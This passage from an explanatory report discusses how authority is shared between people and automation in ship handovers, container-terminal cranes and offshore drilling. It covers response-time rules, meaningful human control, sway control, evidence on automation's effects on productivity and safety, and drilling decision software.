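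Even a capable operator and a capable machine can get a handover wrong. A driver may press a button and believe that the automation is now steering when it has not accepted control, which leaves nobody steering. Pilots guard against this with a spoken exchange, in which one says "I take control" and the other answers "You have it". Similarly, the HAVEit automation withdrew only on clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond, it brought the vehicle to a safe stop.

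A ship can use much the same sequence. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) describes a controller that sends a request to an operator ashore when traffic becomes too dense. The controller stays in control while it waits. If the operator does not respond in time, the ship enters a fallback state, for example by stopping and holding its position.

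They also require the designer to assign every function, in every situation, to exactly one arrangement. In simplified form, if O is the set of all situations within the operational envelope, then for each function

O_person ∩ O_machine = ∅ and O_person ∪ O_machine = O

If the person's authority overlapped with the machine's, both could steer, and a gap between them would leave nobody steering. The rule against overlaps and gaps suits handovers better than protective limits. When software caps the pumping rate that a driller chooses, both influence the rate in the same situation, unless the designer counts choosing the rate and capping it as separate functions.

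### Matching authority to ability

Authority is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it. A framework from research on automated vehicles relates authority and responsibility to two other terms: ability, which means having the skill, time, information and equipment to act properly, and control, which is actual influence on what happens. For each party and each task, the framework asks that

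responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be permitted to control only what they can handle, and should be held responsible only for what they were permitted to control. Whoever has more control should also carry more responsibility. The people and companies behind the machine bear its share of the responsibility.

The framework separates authority to control from authority to change who is in control. An automated car may be allowed to steer but not to take the steering from its driver. It can then only propose a change. Designers may let the car take over in an emergency, as in HAVEit.

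Suppose a supervisor ashore has the right to override a ship's automation, and company procedure holds the supervisor responsible for the ship's movements. The display shows an upcoming turn 20 seconds before the ship crosses another vessel's bow. The supervisor needs a minute to understand the situation, and the ships collide. The supervisor had full authority on paper and now carries full responsibility, but had no ability to stop the turn, which the machine alone controlled.

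The company could announce turns earlier, make the machine wait for approval, or give the responsibility to the people who set the machine's rules. Better training would help less, because a supervisor who took 40 seconds instead of a minute would still be too late.

The inequality is less exact than it looks. A court can divide the blame 80 to 20 after an accident, but beforehand people describe responsibility in words, and authority has no unit. Ability also changes from minute to minute, with fog or fatigue, while the procedure that grants authority stays the same. Designers sometimes accept a mismatch knowingly, as in HAVEit, where the driver kept authority over an emergency manoeuvre that he or she was too slow to manage.

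### Constrained autonomy

Time is the part of ability that is easiest to measure, and Rødseth has built a rule on it with several colleagues. Under constrained autonomy, the machine may act alone only while it can guarantee the operator enough time to respond:

T_DL > T_MR

T_MR is the maximum response time, the longest the operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. T_DL is the response deadline, the shortest time the automation can keep the operation safe by itself.

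Suppose two ships are closing at a combined speed of 20 knots, and avoiding action must begin six minutes before they would collide. If the system reliably detects the other ship at a distance of d nautical miles, and v is the closing speed in knots, the time left for the operator in minutes is

T_DL = 60d/v − 6

Detection at four miles comes 12 minutes before the collision and leaves the operator six minutes. At three miles, it comes nine minutes before and leaves three minutes. An operator who needs five minutes is therefore too slow unless detection comes at about 3.7 miles or farther.

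The system has to monitor its own detection range and call the operator when fog begins to shorten it, even if the sea ahead looks empty, because a warning that comes only when another ship is detected may be too late. The ship can also slow down to gain time. At a closing speed of 16 knots, detection at three miles leaves just over five minutes before avoiding action must begin, if that action still takes six minutes.

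All of this depends on T_MR, and estimates of it vary widely. Rødseth and colleagues suggest roughly one minute for a crew member who is awake but busy with something else, and 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. Rødseth and Wennersberg think it very likely that an operator in a remote centre could take over in less than a minute. They base this partly on driving experiments in which seven seconds appeared to be enough, but acknowledge that coming to understand a ship's situation is a different process.

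Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that in a crisis it can take much longer, 10 minutes, to observe, understand and act correctly. These figures do not flatly contradict each other, because taking the controls is not the same as acting correctly. But a maximum has to cover the slow cases. With a T_MR of 10 minutes, the system in the example would have to detect the other ship more than 5.3 miles away, so neither of the two detection distances would be enough.

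The response time also depends on what else the operator is doing. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume a control room in which each operator looks after up to six ships and passes complicated incidents to colleagues. If two ships need attention at once, each incident takes five minutes and no colleague is free, the second ship waits five minutes before the operator can turn to it. Each function on a ship also has its own deadline, and the shortest one determines how soon the operator must respond. If a possible collision needs attention within six minutes and an engine room failure within two, the operator has two minutes to respond.

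In return for these restrictions, the operator can stop watching. Rødseth and Wennersberg prefer this to having someone monitor a single ship on which nothing happens for hours, because that person loses track of the situation. This benefit is plausible, but when Rødseth proposed constrained autonomy in Lee and Rødseth's conference proceedings, he said neither he nor his team had tested it. He was also unsure how easily designers could find the limits. It may be fairly simple to say in what weather a sensor can recognise an object of a given size, but it is harder to say when traffic becomes too complicated, because nobody can reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do.

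The rule is less useful for some cranes and wells. A yard crane that can safely stop at any moment easily meets the condition, because it can wait almost indefinitely for its operator. In a well, starting a pump too hard can crack the rock almost at once, too fast for any operator to respond, so a protective limit works better there.

### Meaningful human control

An operator with plenty of time may still have little real say. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in charge of decisions to use lethal force. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, the principle won wide support although policy-makers and designers had no detailed theory of what it meant. They set out to supply one, drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. They propose two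 conditions that a system must meet:

- **Tracking:** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** It is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls. The drilling software's pumping limit could meet both. It meets the tracking condition if it slows the pumps when the rock is really at risk, as its installers intended, and the tracing condition if particular engineers properly understood what the limit would do when they chose it. The approver who presses a button by reflex may fail the test despite being asked every time, and so may the supervisor who gets 20 seconds' warning. The company can name either of them as responsible, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider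 it unfair to blame someone who lacked the knowledge, capacity or opportunity to control the outcome.

Tracking raises the question of whose reasons the software should follow. The oil company may want a well finished quickly, while the drilling contractor worries about its equipment and the installation manager about everyone on board. Software that follows one party's reasons may ignore another's. Moral reasons presumably come first, but people on a rig can sincerely disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

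Researchers have already applied the idea of meaningful human control to offshore work. Ringstad (2020) presented a joint Norwegian oil and gas industry initiative on it, planned for 2021 to 2025 and led by SINTEF. SINTEF's project description (2022) covers drilling, process control, offshore energy and new kinds of automated shipping. For drilling and wells, SINTEF's *Automation and autonomous systems* recommends applying the principles of meaningful human control to health, safety and the environment. It finds that automation has generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with its users. Johnsen and Aminoff (2025) have since used the idea to update CRIOP, a Norwegian method for reviewing control rooms.

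Johnsen and Park define meaningful human control as people's ability to control a system, including its technology and organisation, to avoid accidents, within human abilities and limitations. This is mainly a standard for safety, whereas the philosophers were also concerned with who could fairly be blamed. It is also more practical for engineers. Johnsen and Park recommend analysing safety-critical tasks step by step, designing alarms that help people understand the situation, and testing displays with the people who will use them. They also complain that human factors are often an afterthought in the oil and gas industry.

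Meaningful human control is hard to measure in either sense. Johnsen and Park say that the concept must be defined and specified to be useful, and that accidents reveal its quality. Accidents are a poor gauge because a badly designed control room can go years without one. Engineers can get earlier evidence by timing operators' responses, tracking their eye movements or asking them to rate their workload. These methods test whether an operator could have stopped the machine in time, but there is no comparable test of whether the machine was following the right people's reasons.

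## How far is crane control automated, and who decides?

A container moving from a ship to a truck can pass through most of the ways of sharing authority described above. An operator with a joystick lifts it off the ship while software damps the swing. A driverless vehicle takes it to the yard, where a crane stacks it without an operator. Later, a person may guide it onto the truck.

Before a crane lifts a container, a terminal operating system, the software that tracks every container and machine, assigns the container to a crane and to a slot in the yard. According to *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), this software directs the equipment's movements as well as tracking them. An operator who controls every movement of the hook may therefore have little say in which container comes next.

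### Lifting the container off the ship

A ship-to-shore crane stands on rails along the quay and has a boom that reaches out over the ship. The spreader, a steel frame that locks onto the container's top corners, hangs from a trolley that runs along the boom. Getting the spreader onto those corners is difficult because the ship moves along the quay and away from it. People may also be on deck undoing the rods and fittings that hold the containers in place. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis (2023), in *Container Terminal Automation*, count this lashing work among the main sources of accidents, and automated terminals still need people to do it.

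Engineers first automated the parts of the lift that happen away from the ship. In *Automated container terminals are taking off*, an article from about 2015 for the crane-control supplier ABB, Henriksson describes cranes that can measure the outline of the ship and its stacks and follow a path that clears them. They can also measure the position of the waiting vehicle and land the container on it. On a crane with two trolleys, the operator only has to bring the container to a platform on the crane, and the second trolley can take it down to the vehicle automatically.

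Picking up and setting down containers on the ship has remained mostly manual. *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (MarineLink, 2026) reports that ABB announced a system in May 2026 to automate this part too. ABB says that quay cranes still rely heavily on manual control, and that operators with the new system will supervise several cranes from an office instead of driving one. The company names no terminal that uses the system and gives no results.

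People still drive the quay cranes at phase IV of Shanghai's Yangshan port, one of the world's largest automated terminals. *How Shanghai powers the world's fastest port operations?* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online, describes operators using joysticks in control centres more than 30 kilometres away.

### Taking out the swing

By the pendulum formula given earlier, a load on a 30-metre rope swings with a period T of about 11 seconds. *Anti-Sway and Positioning Adaptive Control of a Double-Pendulum Effect Crane System* notes that a swinging load takes several periods to settle. In *Modelling and simulation of ship-to-shore operations for productivity analysis*, Koivula (2019) built a simulation for the crane maker Kalmar in which a quay crane working without interference made about 30 moves an hour, or one every two minutes. Waiting three periods for the load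 to settle would take about 33 seconds, more than a quarter of that time.

The simplest form of sway control needs no measurement of the swing. Suppose the operator asks the trolley to go from rest to speed V. If the trolley reaches V in one jump, the load lags behind and keeps swinging. The controller instead splits the command into two equal jumps, 5.5 seconds apart, which is half a period. Let s be how far the load is ahead of the trolley, and ω = 2π/T. The first jump causes the swing

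s₁ = −(V/2ω) sin ωt

and the second, half a period later, causes

s₂ = −(V/2ω) sin(ωt − π) = +(V/2ω) sin ωt

The two add up to zero. Physically, the load first falls behind the trolley and then swings forward. After 5.5 seconds it is directly below the trolley and moving over the ground at exactly V. If the trolley speeds up to V at that moment, the load and trolley travel on together.

A single jump to 2 metres per second would leave the load swinging 3.5 metres to each side. With the split command, the load lags by 1.75 metres once and then hangs still, but the trolley takes 5.5 seconds to reach full speed. Real trolleys need time to accelerate, but the method works just as well with two identical gradual accelerations half a period apart. It also works in reverse for stopping.

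The delay has to match the rope's length, which changes whenever the crane hoists while travelling, so the controller has to track that length. If the load hangs on 20 metres of rope and the controller still waits 5.5 seconds, about a third of the swing remains. A heavy spreader and the load below it can behave as a double pendulum, which has two natural periods, and one delay cannot in general cancel the swing at both.

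Splitting commands cannot cancel swing caused by wind. *A New Payload Swing Angle Sensing Device and Its Accuracy* divides sway control into open-loop methods, such as the split command, and closed-loop methods, which measure the swing and correct it as it happens. Closed-loop control can deal with wind, but it needs a sensor that works in rain and glare.

In both cases the operator chooses where the load goes and the machine adjusts how the trolley gets there. An operator who does not know about the delay may push the lever harder when the trolley seems slow to respond.

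### Reading containers and preventing collisions

Cameras on the crane read the number painted on each container, so nobody has to stand near the load with a list. ABB says that its system, on all seven quay cranes of the Exolgan terminal in Buenos Aires, also confirms where on the ship each container ends up. At Rio Grande in Brazil, according to ABB, clerks correct the system's records remotely. Letting the software act first and a person correct it afterwards is reasonable for a misread number, if the clerk finds the error before the container is loaded onto the wrong ship.

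A crane's protective limits must override the operator immediately, because a collision can't be corrected afterwards. *The path to port automation*, a 2020 brochure from the Finnish crane maker Konecranes, lists two such limits. One keeps the load from hitting a stack. The other, truck lift prevention, stops the crane if the operator tries to hoist a container that is still locked to a truck, which would lift the truck with the driver inside.

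A crane's load keeps swinging after the trolley stops. Suppose a trolley is moving at 2 metres per second with the load on 30 metres of rope. The sensors take half a second to detect a stack, and the trolley brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared. It covers one metre before braking and four while braking, and the load then swings nearly three metres past it. The protection must therefore act almost eight metres from the stack, unless the braking also cancels the swing. A simple emergency stop close to the stack could swing the load into it.

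### In the yard

Yard cranes are easier to automate because they run on rails or tyres over blocks of containers, the ground does not move, and the terminal can fence people out. The computer already has a record of where each container is because a machine put it there. Once the terminal operating system issues a job, the crane can travel, lower its spreader, lift and stack without a person. Someone in the control room handles unexpected problems, such as a badly placed container or an unclear sensor reading.

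Many systems stack containers automatically but leave the handover to trucks to people, because trucks have drivers. Konecranes describes the terminal in Semarang, Indonesia, where cranes have stacked automatically since 2016 while people at remote desks handle the trucks. GAO calls equipment semi-automated if an operator, in the cab or elsewhere, guides the container for the final inches. Henriksson maintains that cranes can also make the handover to trucks automatically, with proper safety arrangements.

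In June 2023, GAO found automated yard gantry cranes at four of the ten largest US container ports and at nine of ten foreign ports it chose from among the world's busiest. Six of the foreign ports had remotely operated quay cranes, but none of the US ports did. GAO counted a port if a single terminal had the equipment, so these figures are a poor measure of how many containers the cranes handle.

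Counts of "fully automated" terminals differ mostly because sources define the phrase differently. Knatz and colleagues found 18, counting any terminal that automates both the transport from quay to yard and the stacking in the yard, even if a person drives every quay crane. At about the same time, the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, said that fully automated container terminals did not yet exist, according to Hansa's *case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021). Freight News adds that the Forum found no terminal with completely automated quay cranes.

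### Cranes at sea and on building sites

An offshore crane often stands on a vessel that moves with the waves, and it may have to place its load on the seabed. Heave compensation corrects for the vessel's motion. Sensors measure how the crane tip rises and falls, and the winch pays out rope as the tip rises and hauls it in as the tip falls. The operator sets the lowering speed, and the machine adds this correction. If the tip moves up and down by A sin ωt, the winch has to pay out rope at Aω cos ωt. For a movement of one metre each way every eight seconds, that is up to 0.8 metres per second, reversing direction every four seconds. A delay of 0.3 seconds would leave the load moving by about 24 centimetres each way.

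Landing a load on a supply boat is harder because the boat moves independently, and sensors on the crane's vessel do not measure its motion. The operator has to watch the boat's deck and choose when to lower the load, usually with help from the crew there. If the hook catches on the boat, the next wave can pull hard enough to damage the crane. Offshore cranes therefore commonly have an overload system that lets the rope run out, even if the operator is trying to hoist. This would drop a personnel basket, so designers normally disable the system for lifts of people.

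Construction cranes lift loads of many shapes, on freshly tied slings, over sites that change from week to week. Researchers have tested swing control for cranes of this general type on rigs. *Research on anti-swing control system of slewing crane based on fuzzy PID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers cranes that turn, which makes the load swing both outwards and sideways. On a test platform, a mechanism with four motor-driven ropes reduced the two swing angles by 88% and 75% compared with no swing control. The result therefore doesn't show how the mechanism would compare with a skilled operator on a windy site.

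A crane still needs a signaller even when its load swings less. The signaller checks that the slings sit properly, that the receiving workers are ready and that nobody's hands are under the load. A hook camera can show the operator some of this, but the operator cannot use it to agree with a worker behind a wall that it is safe to lower. The US rules require routes that keep workers out from under the load as far as possible, and allow only those needed to receive it to stand in the fall zone while it lands. Those workers depend on the operator and the signaller understanding each other. An automatic crane would need a reliable way to detect these workers and a way for them to stop it.

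### What terminals are buying in 2026

Recent orders show that terminals are automating cranes unevenly. The new quay crane that the CSP terminal in Bilbao commissioned in June 2026 has an improved operator's cab, cameras and anti-collision systems, according to Maritime Professional's *CSP Bilbao Terminal Invests $11m in New Post-Panamax Crane*. In Hamburg, the port operator HHLA put its first remote-controlled rail cranes into service at the Altenwerder terminal, a pioneer of automation. PortNews' *HHLA launches remote-controlled rail cranes at Hamburg terminal* reports that an operator can also run one of them, an older crane with new controls, from its cab.

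Eurogate has ordered four automated stacking cranes for Wilhelmshaven, due for handover in 2028, according to PortNews' *Eurogate orders four automated cranes for Wilhelmshaven*. Konecranes, the supplier, says it has delivered or has in operation more than 600 cranes of this type, with built-in sway prevention.

Machine learning is already used around some cranes. People's Daily Online's *Qingdao Port pushes intelligence deployment* describes two AI systems that do not control the cranes themselves: one plans where ships will berth, and the other checks camera images for safety violations. A port manager puts the planner's accuracy at around 80%. ABB says its new quay system uses AI together with sensor data to control container position and crane movements. It does not say which parts of the system it trained on data, or whether conventional software can override them.

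### Are automated terminals faster?

Manufacturers and operators report large gains. An official of the company that runs Yangshan phase IV told People's Daily Online that its control system had increased loading efficiency and yard capacity by about 30% compared with traditional operations. The article also reports that a single crane there has made more than 60 moves an hour. That figure is a peak, and the terminal's cranes can lift two containers at once, so it cannot be compared with an average for ordinary cranes. Reports of how much the terminal handles also differ. People's Daily Online reports that phase IV handled more than 8 million standard containers in 2025, while The Maritime Executive's *Shanghai Smashes Record Handling Over 200,000 TEU in One Day* gives 7.45 million for Yangshan.

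Independent sources are much less enthusiastic. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021) covered 53 terminals with some automation, about 4% of world capacity. Freight News reports that it found them no more productive than conventional terminals, and that a port's organisation, specialisation, location and size mattered more than its level of automation. According to Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned*, the Forum saw gains only at gateway terminals, which handle cargo travelling to and from inland areas, and only at those with consistent volumes. However, one person in the industry told GAO that automation suits transshipment ports better, because moving containers from ship to ship is simpler than sending them inland.

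GAO found no usable outcome data for its study and too little published research to draw broad conclusions, so it relied on interviews with 34 ports, terminal operators and other organisations. Most said automation can increase capacity, partly because automated cranes can stack containers more closely. But two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years, which they had not expected. Another said automation had helped make its terminal the most productive in the United States and doubled its capacity, though the new equipment broke down more often.

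Most of the few published figures suggest that automated and remotely operated cranes are slower. Knatz and colleagues cite the TraPac terminal in Los Angeles, which planned for 27 quay-crane moves an hour and at first achieved 20. They also quote an unnamed manager who said that remotely operated quay cranes took 20 to 30% longer per cycle than cranes with someone in the cab. That would reduce Koivula's rate of 30 moves an hour to between 23 and 25. The consultancy McKinsey reports in *The future of automated ports* that practitioners it surveyed considered automated ports generally less productive, though more predictable.

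Some of the research comes from parties to the dispute. APM Research Lab describes two studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach, one for the employers' association and one with union funding. The employers' study found that containers moved faster after automation. The union-funded study attributed the increase in cargo to diversion from other terminals and to larger sites. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations. A review by the transport research centre CENIT found that the data pointed to reduced productivity, according to ECTRI's *New CENIT report on Automated Container Terminals*. CENIT had also studied the question for dockworkers' unions, including the International Transport Workers' Federation, according to the Federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation*. This connection is a reason to check CENIT's work, although its conclusion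 is close to the Forum's.

One likely reason for the modest results is that a terminal moves only as fast as its slowest link:

terminal rate ≤ min(quay cranes, transport, yard cranes)

If the quay cranes are the bottleneck, faster stacking in the yard doesn't unload a ship sooner. Automated equipment also loses time on jobs outside its routine. GAO's interviewees mentioned fog and rain that block the cameras' view, and unexpected situations that need a person. The best argument for automating a yard may be that it saves land and makes the work more regular, so a terminal with plenty of land and changeable traffic would have less reason to automate.

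### Are they safer?

The case on safety is stronger, though none of these studies measured it very well. One operator told GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before automation, some of them fatal, and none since it adopted automated gantry cranes, though GAO does not say how many months that covers. If injuries had continued at an average of two a month, the chance of even three months without one would be about 1 in 400, so the drop at this terminal was probably real. But this is one operator's account of its own site, and the terminal may have changed other things at the same time.

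In 2021, Knatz and colleagues asked managers at 32 of the 62 automated terminals then in operation to rate the benefits of automation from 0 to 7. Safety scored highest, with 19 managers giving it the maximum and only one reporting no improvement. Savings in the cost of handling each container fell short of expectations. The managers were judging projects their own companies had paid for, and they rated their original expectations after seeing the results. Knatz and colleagues also cite a 2014 finding by Grau that conversion to full automation could reduce the injury rate by 40%.

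The International Transport Forum also saw no compelling case for automation on productivity, handling costs or safety, according to WorldCargo News' *Port automation ‘not entirely convincing’, says report*. Disagreement about safety can come partly from the choice of measure. Suppose a terminal has six injuries a year in 60,000 hours of yard work and eight in 40,000 hours of lashing. If automation removes all the yard work and lashing stays as dangerous as before, injuries fall from 14 to eight, but the rate rises from 1.4 to 2 per 10,000 hours because only the more dangerous work is left.

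Much of the benefit in the yard probably comes from the fence, because people who aren't near a moving container can't be hit by it, whether software or a person with a joystick is moving it. The benefit is therefore clearer evidence for taking people out of the yard than for letting software make the decisions.

### Who does what

The table describes common arrangements. Individual terminals and sites differ, most of all in how they load trucks.

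| Function | Senses | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next container and its slot | Cameras and position sensors | Terminal operating system | Terminal operating system | Cranes and vehicles | Control-room staff |
| Picking up from the ship | Operator, with cameras and lasers | Mostly the operator | Operator | Crane, on the operator's command | Operator; protective limits override the operator |
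| Sway control | Machine | Machine | Machine, within the operator's command | Machine | Operator, by changing the command |
| Reading container numbers | Cameras | Software | Software | Software updates the record | Clerk, afterwards |
| Landing on a driverless vehicle | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Operator |
| Stacking in a fenced yard | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Control-room operator |
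| Loading a truck with a driver | Operator and machine | Operator and machine | Operator for the final inches | Crane | Operator; protective limits override the operator |
| Collision and truck-lift protection | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine stops the crane | Not the operator, unless there is a bypass |
| Heave compensation offshore | Machine | Machine | Machine, within the operator's command | Winch | Operator |
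| Construction lift | Operator and signaller | Operator and signaller | Operator, within the lift plan | Crane, on the operator's command | Anyone can signal a stop; the operator can refuse the lift |

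## How far is drilling automated, and who decides?

Drilling automation ranges from cameras that warn the crew about loose rock to software that can close a well by itself. Few rigs have all of these functions. They tend to come from different companies, so it is harder to say who decides on a drilling rig than on a crane.

### Advice

Mud returning from the well runs over shakers, vibrating screens that catch pieces of rock. DrillDocs (2026) sells cameras that watch these screens and measure the size, shape and quantity of the pieces. Its software alerts the crew to warning signs such as cavings, which are pieces that have broken off the wall of the hole. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is installing the system on more of the rigs it hires. The crew decides what to do about an alert. Alerts may arrive late because the pieces take time to reach the screens. If the mud rises at one metre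 a second, cavings from 3,000 metres down take 50 minutes.

Other systems combine measurements from the surface and the well to advise on drilling performance and risk. JPT's *Collaboration Allows Introduction of Automated Advisory System in Offshore Well* describes one that an oil company and a service company jointly introduced in exploration wells. A driller can usually follow such advice within the agreed drilling programme, but needs the oil company's consent to depart from the programme.

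### Weight on the bit

An autodriller lowers the drill string at whatever rate keeps a chosen weight on the bit. It estimates the actual weight on the bit by subtracting the load on the hook from the weight of the string hanging free in the mud. If the string weighs 100 tonnes and the hook is carrying 85, about 15 tonnes should be resting on the bit. In a sloping hole, some of that weight rests on the wall instead, so the figure is only an estimate.

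Choosing the right weight on the bit is harder than holding it. Extra weight makes little difference at first, then speeds up drilling sharply, and beyond the "founder point" it stops helping or slows drilling. In *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, Eric Cayeux and his colleagues locate this point by running many versions of a model of the bit and rock, and favouring those that best match the measured weight, torque and speed. Their software then searches in small steps for a combination of weight, rotation and pumping that drills faster, preferably changing one setting at a time.

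The software company Corva sends drilling settings to rigs over the internet. In *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation*, Fox draws on the company's experience to report how much delay is acceptable. With a round trip of five to seven seconds, the software adjusts the settings about as promptly as an attentive driller. At 15 seconds it may respond too late when a pipe joint catches in the hole, at 30 seconds it handles thin layers of different rock poorly, and at 60 seconds most automatic control becomes impractical. Fox recommends leaving the fast work to controllers on the rig, which react 25 to 30 times a second.

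The driller sets the limits in this arrangement. The rig rejects any setting outside them, and if the connection fails, control should return to the driller at once. Several oil companies require the software to display a reason for every automatic change. Without one, a driller may think the software is underperforming when it uses less weight than the limit allows to reduce vibration.

### Adding pipe

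To add a stand of pipe, the crew stops drilling, clamps the string at the rig floor with wedges called slips, disconnects the top drive, screws in the new pipe and resumes drilling. Much of this is repetitive work with heavy steel, which suits a programmed sequence. The driller typically starts the sequence and can stop it at any step.

Two of ExxonMobil's more than 30 rigs in the Permian Basin, the largest US oilfield, use robotic pipe handling, according to Reuters' *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian in push for* (2026). A contractor in an office on the rig directs the robotic arms from a screen, and the rig's employees consult the company's centre in Houston about the precise movements. Exxon wants half its Permian fleet to work this way by 2028. About a third of significant drilling injuries happen on the rig floor, an Exxon executive told Reuters, so removing workers from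 the floor could prevent at most about a third of them.

Automation can also take over individual steps. The rig owner Seadrill has ordered automatic slips from the equipment maker Huisman, according to Drilling Contractor's *Seadrill to deploy Huisman’s AS605X Auto Slip system*. Huisman says the slips could save up to 2.5 days on a 60-day well, or about 4%.

The pumps stop for each connection and the mud stiffens, so a sequence that handles the pipe perfectly can still damage the well. Cayeux and colleagues' software therefore calculates how long to wait after the first increase in flow before the pumps may speed up again, and how fast they may accelerate.

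### Steering with late and sparse data

Instruments near the bit send their readings to the surface as pressure pulses in the mud. At five bits a second, ten readings of 12 bits each take 24 seconds to arrive, and nothing arrives while the pumps are off. The instruments also sit behind the bit, so if they are 15 metres back and the bit advances 30 metres an hour, they take half an hour to reach the rock that the bit is cutting now. By then, a hole that is off course by two degrees will have strayed half a metre.

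Surface measurements arrive sooner but may be inaccurate. In JPT's *Trends in Remote Operations and Drilling Systems Automation*, John de Wardt says traditional rig sensors have errors of around ±20% for some key data, including the weight on the bit and the volume of mud in the tanks. He adds that engineers record a well's path to two decimal places even where the uncertainty is several metres.

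Some drilling systems now steer automatically for long stretches. An instrument near the bit senses the surrounding rock, and software updates a map of the reservoir and sends the steering tool a new command. The oil company's geologists and the service company's directional driller used to make steering decisions one at a time. With this closed loop, they agree on the target and boundaries beforehand, then supervise.

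In March 2026, ExxonMobil and the service company Halliburton announced a well off Guyana that combined this kind of steering with automatic control of the rig. The driller did not have to touch the controls in the reservoir section, according to the trade magazine Offshore. Offshore also reports that Equinor and the service company SLB drilled a 2.6-kilometre section off Brazil in 2024 that was 99% autonomous. If the percentage refers to distance, people drilled the other 26 metres, and it matters a lot whether those were routine or the hardest part.

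Akkaoui (2026), writing for SLB in *Where automation ends and truly autonomous drilling begins*, agrees with de Wardt that companies call too many systems autonomous. He gives the example of a rig with separate systems for speed and steering. The speed system drills so fast that the steering system cannot hold its course, while cuttings pile up in the hole. The driller has to keep correcting both and may find it almost easier to work by hand.

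### Estimating the well and choosing an action

Cayeux and colleagues treat the choice of what to do next as a single problem. Their software chooses whether to keep drilling, perhaps more slowly, pause to clear cuttings by moving the pipe up and down, or pause for a friction test, which measures the drag on the pipe but doesn't deepen the hole.

The software cannot track everything in the well, so it represents the well's state, s, with seven numbers: the depth of the hole, plus the real value and the system's latest estimate of each of three kinds of friction. The three kinds are the drag on the pipe as it slides, the drag as it turns, and the resistance to mud flowing up the annulus.

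Just after a measurement, the estimate should be close to the real value. The real value then drifts as cuttings build up, so the software fits a line through past measurements and extends it:

μ(t) = a + bt + ε

Here μ is the friction, t is the time and ε is a random error. The result is a range of likely values, which generally widens as the last measurement gets older.

Next, the software needs to predict how each action would affect the friction. The researchers had a simulator drill the planned well repeatedly with randomly chosen actions. Five days of computing produced ten drilled sections and about 100 examples of each type of action.

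The last ingredient is the cost of each action, which is the estimate of working time and likely trouble described earlier. The software can then look for the action that minimises the expected time to the end of the section:

V(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + E(V(s′))]

V(s) is the expected time still needed from state s, C is the time action a takes, s′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. This is a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when the results of actions are uncertain. Solving it gives a policy, which assigns an action to every state. When the well turns out better or worse than predicted, the software looks up a different action instead of following a fixed plan.

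Suppose a friction test takes 10 minutes and freeing a stuck pipe takes a day. If the test lowers the chance of sticking from 1% to 0.2%, the expected time lost falls from 14.4 minutes to 12.9, including the test, so testing is slightly better. If the chance without a test is only 0.5%, the expected loss is 7.2 minutes, less than the test takes, so the software should drill on. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method's reasoning. In one simulated comparison, the researchers raised only the uncertainty, keeping the average estimates the same, and the system then recommended a friction test.

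Accurate estimates also matter because the alarm thresholds depend on them. If the software overestimates the friction, a dangerous pull on the pipe may look normal. An underestimate sets off the alarm during a normal pull and stops the work.

The researchers tested the method on a virtual rig, drilling the last 300 metres of a 1,300-metre well. Pressure hazards played no significant part, because a blockage in the annulus would barely have changed the pump pressure in that well. This made the test fairly easy. Noise in real measurements would also make the state harder to estimate. The method measures everything in time, so a blowout differs from a stuck pipe only in the number of hours lost. The optimiser should not be able to break a pressure limit to save ten minutes, which is a good reason to keep the protective limits separate from it, as the researchers do.

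The system acts without a person approving each action. If an automatic recovery fails, the software puts the well into a safe mode and the driller takes over. According to Cayeux and colleagues, every decision must be understandable to a person, but this is difficult to achieve.

### A limit on pulling speed

The condition for well pressure given earlier can be worked through with numbers. Mud of 1,500 kg/m³ at a depth of 3,000 metres gives

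p = ρgh = 1,500 × 9.81 × 3,000 ≈ 441 bar

If the fluid in the rock is at 430 bar and the pressure in the well is 441 bar, the margin is 11 bar. If the driller asks to pull the pipe at a speed that lowers the well pressure by 15 bar, that pressure would drop to 426 bar and fluid from the rock could flow into the well.

The machine therefore caps the speed. Suppose the company wants to keep 3 bar in reserve, leaving 8 bar for pulling the pipe. If the drop in pressure is proportional to the speed, the cap is just over half the speed the driller asked for.

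The cap also depends on whether the pumps are running. If they are running and friction adds 12 bar, full speed leaves 438 bar, which is safe. When the pumps are off, the software lowers the cap according to how long the mud has been standing and stiffening.

All of this assumes that the pressure in the rock is 430 bar. If it is actually 435, the capped speed still lets the pressure in the well fall to 433 and risks a kick, even though the software has worked as designed. The driller may see signs of this that are not in the model's data, but can only respond by going slower, stopping or closing the well.

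### Managed pressure drilling

In some wells the gap between too little and too much pressure is so narrow that stopping the pumps for a connection can cause a kick. Managed pressure drilling deals with this by sealing the top of the annulus and letting the mud out through an adjustable valve, the choke. Closing the choke a little adds a pressure p_c throughout the well:

p = ρgh + Δp + p_c

Suppose the crew uses lighter mud that gives 418 bar at the same depth. Friction adds 15 bar and the choke 5, for a total of 438. When the pumps stop, the friction disappears and the choke has to supply all 20 bar. If it reacts too late, the pressure falls to 423 bar, below the 430 bar in the rock.

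An automatic choke can respond much more steadily than a person turning a valve. *Demonstration of Automated Pressure Control System for Assisted Well Control Offshore Norway* reports that, in tests observed by the classification society DNV, a related system held the pressure in the pipe at the surface to within 1 bar, and to within 2 bar in an approximation of real well control. But the pressure at the bottom of the well still has to come from a model or a slow signal.

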